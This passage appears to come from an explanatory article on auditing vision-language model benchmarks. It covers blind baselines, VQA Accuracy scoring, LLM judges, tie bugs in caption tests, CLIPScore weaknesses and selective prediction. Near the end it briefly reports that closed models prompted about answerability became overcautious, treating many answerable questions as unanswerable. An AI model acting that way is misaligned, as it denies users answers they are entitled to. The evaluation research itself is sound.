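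Testing a model without the images shows only what it can already guess. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, also ask what a model could learn to guess. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been tested once. Any improvement over the model before this training comes from patterns in the benchmark's own text.

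Training raised the blind score from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding with videos of rooms, and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench. Both benchmarks' questions come from templates, which leave regularities in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases that include them.

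On MMMU, by contrast, training barely changed the language model's score, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly used knowledge it already had. That isn't cheating, but questions it can answer this way don't test whether it can interpret the image.

Patterns in the text can also make training look more effective than it was. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. The first result alone could have been mistaken for a large improvement in understanding space.

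People can still write tests that require the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people write questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two others. Answers are free-form, and only 522 of 3,466 proposed tasks survived three rounds of review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, while humans scored 93.1%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% and passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts. Most of its successes were on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up the details.

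### A weak test and a blind model are different things

A high blind score shows that a test is weak, but not that a model ignores images when it has them. A model that gets 90% with the images and 60% without may have used every image, including those it didn't need.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models do use the images. The researchers gave six fairly small open models questions about 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, including AI2D. The models answered 40% to 69% correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. The scores without images are far lower than Yuan and colleagues' blind scores for AI2D and MMMU, perhaps because more than a third of the images were charts or contained text to read, and their contents are hard to guess. The models and the form of the questions also differed.

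Weak questions may also distort the ranking of models less than their scores. After Yuan and colleagues removed questions that were guessable, too easy or faulty, 27 models ranked in almost the same order as before (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean no change). A flawed benchmark may therefore give a reasonable idea of which model is best, but it will not accurately measure a model's visual ability.

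To find out whether a particular model is using the image, one has to change the image and see whether the answer changes as it should, as paired tests do.

### How to audit a benchmark

The research suggests the following procedure for anyone who builds a benchmark or chooses one.

1. Give several strong models the questions and answer options without the images, and tell them to guess. Some models refuse to answer when there is no image. Brown and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals as wrong answers, which can make a test look safer than it is.

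2. Subtract what luck would achieve. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses the ratio (blind score − chance) / (score with image − chance). If a model gets 85% with the images and 55% without on questions with four options, the ratio is 30/60, so half of its success above chance is possible without looking. Luck matters even more for single questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had already removed questions that blind models could solve. On 20.2% of its questions, models did no better with the image than without, but blind answers unrelated to the questions would have produced 17.0%.

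3. Train a language model on part of the test's text and see whether it improves on the rest. Keep all questions about the same image in the same part, or the model may learn about the image from the other questions. On one graphics processor, this took Brown and colleagues 36 minutes for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

4. Remove the question and keep the image and answer options, as the makers of a Polish benchmark did in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026). If models still choose correctly, the options give the answer away.

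5. Repair the questions that fail. The best repair is to add a second image with a different answer and give credit only when the model gets both right. Where this is impossible, rewrite the question or delete it. Then repeat the audit, since deleting questions can make other answers too common. It also helps to compare the result with deleting the same number at random. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench, and their fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, while random deletion left it at 12.4.

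6. Publish the blind score next to the ordinary one, so that readers can see how much of a result depends on the images.

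## Scoring answers and comparing models fairly

A test that requires the image can still give misleading results if its scoring marks right answers wrong or is harsher on some models than others.

### VQA Accuracy

The standard score for VQA, called VQA Accuracy, compares a model's answer with those of ten people who saw the image. If *n* of them typed exactly the same answer, the model gets

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

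Suppose ten people answer the question "Where is the hydrant?" and six write "right", two write "sidewalk" and two write "near road". A model that answers "right" scores 1, and a model that answers "sidewalk" scores 2/3. A model that answers "on the right" agrees with the majority but scores 0 because nobody wrote that exact phrase.

The official program actually gives "sidewalk" 0.60, because it leaves out each of the ten people in turn and averages the results. This treats models the same way as people, whose answers can only be compared with those of the other nine. Both "sidewalk" answers remain in eight of the ten rounds, which score 2/3 each, and only one remains in the other two, which score 1/3 each. Each matching person therefore adds 0.3 to the score, up to a maximum of 1.

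Before comparing answers, the program makes all letters lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes articles and most periods, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. "Two dogs." therefore matches "2 dogs", but "helmet" doesn't match "helmets".

Agrawal and colleagues had reasons to be this strict in 2015. Measures of similar meaning often group "left" with "right", and measures designed for whole sentences are little use when 89.32% of answers are a single word. Their models also chose from the 1,000 most common training answers, so they rarely produced unusual wording. But people scored only 72.67% against each other on questions that didn't call for a number or a "yes" or "no", perhaps partly because they chose different words.

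Bordes and colleagues consider exact matching too strict for models that write their answers freely or are tested on an unfamiliar dataset. These models have had no chance to learn that the annotators write "right" rather than "on the right".

### What happened when people re-scored the answers

The main evidence for this claim is *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, in which Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on each of four datasets and tested them on all four. GQA's questions are based on templates and often require several steps of reasoning. Visual Genome has questions about whole images or parts of them, and VizWiz has questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs. The table shows the automatic scores (%) of an ALBEF model that generates its own answers.

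| Fine-tuned on | Tested on VQA v2 | Tested on GQA | Tested on Visual Genome | Tested on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Visual Genome | 33.4 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 47.1 |

Every model did best on the dataset it had trained on. Some of the drop on other datasets came from real mistakes. For example, a ViLBERT model trained on Visual Genome answered "helmet" when asked what protective gear a skateboarder was wearing, although he wore none. But models also lost points for answers like "table" where the reference was "on table".

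To find out how much the scoring mattered, the researchers had people judge ViLBERT's answers to 10,000 questions from each dataset (1,440 from VizWiz). Five people judged each answer, which counted as correct if at least four accepted it. Human judging raised measured accuracy by up to 33.5 points. The increase was usually larger on unfamiliar datasets, which is consistent with the primer's claim.

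It was also larger for the version of ViLBERT that writes its answers than for the version that picks them from a fixed list. The list version usually scored higher under automatic scoring, but the writing version scored higher on all four test sets when people judged the answers. This is a worse problem for anyone choosing between models than scores that are merely too low, because the metric had ranked the wrong model higher.

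Unfamiliar datasets remained harder under human scoring, so strict matching explains only part of the drop. Human scoring also has problems. The raters split three to two on 32% of the questions, for instance over whether "bathroom" answers "Where is the toilet paper?" A few models scored lower with human raters than with the automatic program, partly because some questions have no clear answer, such as "Is the kite flying high enough?"

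### A language model as the judge

Mañas and colleagues examined 400 answers that people had accepted but VQA Accuracy had scored below 0.5, to see why correct answers fail to match. These were the four most common categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

| Reason | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 34.25 | "What are the sticks for?" – "balance" or "pushing" |
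| More or less detail than the references | 27.75 | "What color are the flowers?" – "pink" or "pink and orange and red" |
| Synonym | 21.0 | "no entry" or "do not enter" |
| Bad question or generic answer | 18.0 | "How many sheep are there?" – "many" |

Of the roughly 22,000 answers in the test data, 16.33% received a low automatic score even though people accepted them. The opposite error, a high score for an answer that people rejected, made up only 1.72%.

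Their alternative, LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), uses a large language model (LLM) to grade answers. The prompt contains the question, the human reference answers, the answer being graded and eight worked examples. The LLM explains its reasoning and then rates the answer 1 (incorrect), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (correct), which LAVE converts to 0, 0.5 or 1. The LLM doesn't see the image, and giving it a caption made little difference overall. According to the prompt in Agrawal's slides, the LLM must still mark any answer to a yes/no question as incorrect unless it is "yes" or "no".

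With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human judgments, compared with 0.60 for VQA Accuracy. Two open models, Flan-T5 and Vicuna, reached 0.65 and 0.64 as judges. That is hardly better than the 0.64 reached by a method that gives partial credit for similar spelling and takes much less compute.

LAVE helped most where there was only one reference answer. For BLIP-2 on Visual Genome, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.60. But for a version of BLIP that was more often wrong, VQA Accuracy did slightly better than LAVE on VQA v2 (0.85 against 0.84). Exact matching is good at rejecting wrong answers, while GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

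### Why reformatting answers is unfair

Other researchers kept exact matching and changed the answers, either by making models answer briefly or by rewriting their outputs to resemble the references. Bordes and colleagues object that this prevents a fair comparison. Suppose two models both correctly place the hydrant on the right, but only one team has tuned its prompt to produce one-word answers. That team's model scores 1 and the other scores 0.

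Giving every model the same prompt makes comparisons fairer, but not completely fair. *VHELM* (2024) did this for 22 models on 21 datasets, and turned questions into multiple choice where possible, so models only had to reply with a letter. Models available only through a company's interface did much better than those with downloadable weights. The researchers suspected that many of the downloadable models had failed to follow even simple instructions. If so, some of the gap came from the form of the answers rather than from differences in visual or reasoning ability.

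### The judge's own errors

LLM judges have improved since GPT-3.5, but they still make mistakes. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) checked 250 VLM answers and found that four recent judges from OpenAI and Google agreed closely with one another, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. One of them, GPT-5-mini, also agreed well with human judgments (0.81). Most disagreements arose because the judge was too lenient or only matched keywords.

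In *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a benchmark on logistics hazards, the judge gave the same verdict on repeated runs more than 93% of the time and agreed with human experts more than 87% of the time. The researchers take this as proof that the judge is reliable, but they checked only 100 questions, and a disagreement rate of up to 13% is larger than the gap between many competing models.

Such errors can distort a comparison if they affect some models more than others. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers. Model A is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 10% of its wrong answers, so its score is 0.95 × 60 + 0.10 × 40, or 61%. Model B is right 57% of the time, but its wrong answers sound more plausible and the judge accepts 25% of them. Its score is 0.95 × 57 + 0.25 × 43, or about 65%, so the less accurate model scores higher.

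*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) deals with this by using the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers to estimate a model's accuracy. The paper also lists sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order among judges' known faults. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates how far to trust a panel of judges on each item.

Scores also depend on the choice of judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time but with each other only 76% of the time, so running the same judge again misses much of the uncertainty. A fair comparison uses the same judge and prompt for every model and specifies the judge's version. It also includes a human check of some answers from each model, since the results for one model may not apply to another.

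### Tied scores

Caption-matching tests don't need a judge, because the model only has to score the right caption higher than the wrong one. Bordes and colleagues warn of a programming fault that can inflate the results. Most test programs find the higher score with argmax, a function that returns the position of the largest number in a list. If two numbers are equal, it returns the first, and many benchmarks always list the right caption first, so a tie counts as a correct answer.

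A model whose parameters are all zero gives every caption the same score, so it gets 100% on a test that counts ties as correct. With two captions and random tie-breaking, it would get 50%. Real models can also produce ties if they turn both captions into the same vector. If a model ties on 10% of the items and gets 60% of the rest right, counting ties as correct instead of breaking them randomly raises its score from 59% to 64%.

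The primer's fix is to add a tiny random number to each score or to keep track of ties. The random numbers must be much smaller than the real differences between scores, or they will change results that weren't tied. Running a model that always outputs zero is an easy way to check a benchmark for this fault.

### CLIPScore and small errors in captions

Scoring a model's caption is harder, because people can describe the same picture in many ways. *CLIPScore* (2021) avoided this problem by comparing the caption directly with the image. It matched human ratings better than older measures that compare a caption with reference captions, though it was weaker on news captions, which need knowledge of the context.

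Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether CLIPScore detects small errors. They took questions that ALBEF had answered wrongly and had a language model turn each into two captions, one with ALBEF's answer and one with the right answer. CLIPScore failed to rank the right caption higher in 46.34% of about 38,000 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Two newer measures, UMIC and PAC-S, did about as badly, while people failed in 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs.

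In an example from Agrawal's slides, CLIPScore gives a higher score to a caption with the wrong book title, "muffin", than to one with the correct title, "topology". The paper's scores for the two captions differ from those in the slides, perhaps because it rescales them, but the wrong caption still scores higher (0.546 versus 0.472).

The slides also show that CLIPScore is higher for captions that name large objects and is mostly insensitive to grammar. For an image of a knife and a pizza, "There is a knife" scores 0.62, "There is a pizza" scores 0.72, and the scrambled "A there pizza is" scores 0.74.

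These results are compatible with the good match with human ratings in the original paper. Ahmadi and Agrawal chose caption pairs that share most of their words, with an average overlap of 0.725 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.224 in a dataset often used to test such measures. Human checkers also rejected about 13% of a sample of the captions as faulty. CLIPScore can probably still tell a relevant caption from an irrelevant one, but it is a poor way to compare two good models whose captions differ in a color or a number. The same weakness limits its use as a filter for training data.

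Bordes and colleagues describe methods that check a generated image against its prompt by asking questions about the image. One asks a VQA model whether the image shows what the prompt describes and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Another breaks the prompt into several questions and ignores answers that depend on something the model has said is absent. For example, if the model has said there is no car, a correct answer about the car's color doesn't count. Both methods depend on how good the VQA model is.

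### Declining to answer

Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong. This matters to someone who can't check the answer, such as a blind person asking about a medicine bottle. *Selective prediction* lets a model decline to answer. Evaluators set a limit on *risk*, the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and measure *coverage*, the share of questions it answers within that limit.

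Suppose two models each get 70% right when they answer all 1,000 questions. The first makes 20 errors on the 400 questions it is most confident about, so its coverage at 5% risk is 40%. The second is often confident when it is wrong and can answer only 100 questions before its error rate passes 5%, so its coverage is 10%. A related score, Effective Reliability, penalizes a wrong answer more than a refusal.

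A test of this ability also needs questions that the model should answer. In VizWiz, 28% of the questions are unanswerable, many because the photograph is blurred or misses the object. Agrawal and colleagues found that models trained on VizWiz gave replies like "unanswerable" to 35% of the VQA v2 questions and 65% of the Visual Genome questions, though almost all the questions in both datasets have answers.

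Language priors can also make these tests unreliable. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a small classifier to predict whether a question was answerable, using only the text of the question and its answer options. It was right 90.17% of the time on the MM-UPD benchmark, and 99.84% on one type of question. This doesn't prove that VLMs use the same clues, but a model could do well on MM-UPD without checking whether the image contains the answer.

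He and Chen then built a test without such clues. On average, eight open models declined to answer only 11.4% of its unanswerable questions, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When the researchers asked directly whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. But the closed models also became too cautious, treating only 68.4% of answerable questions as answerable, down from 98.0%. A test that offers "unanswerable" as an option therefore doesn't show whether a model will decline on its own.

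### Hallucination, group differences and memorization

Another check in the primer, CHAIR, measures hallucination by counting the objects in a caption that aren't in the picture, using a fixed list of objects from COCO. Bordes and colleagues warn that it can mislead on long captions, because it may count a remark about what might be nearby as a hallucination and will miss invented objects that aren't on the list. POPE instead uses yes/no questions about objects, only some of which are in the picture. To look for unequal treatment, testers can compare a model's accuracy between groups of people, as *VHELM* does for race, gender and age. But the photographs of one group may have worse labels or come from different sources, so the test data may explain part of a gap. One way to avoid this is to use an image generator to change only a person's apparent gender, keeping the background the same.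 The second model in the memorization test serves as a similar control. The researchers who designed that test also found that hiding random caption words during training greatly reduced memorization without making the model much less useful.
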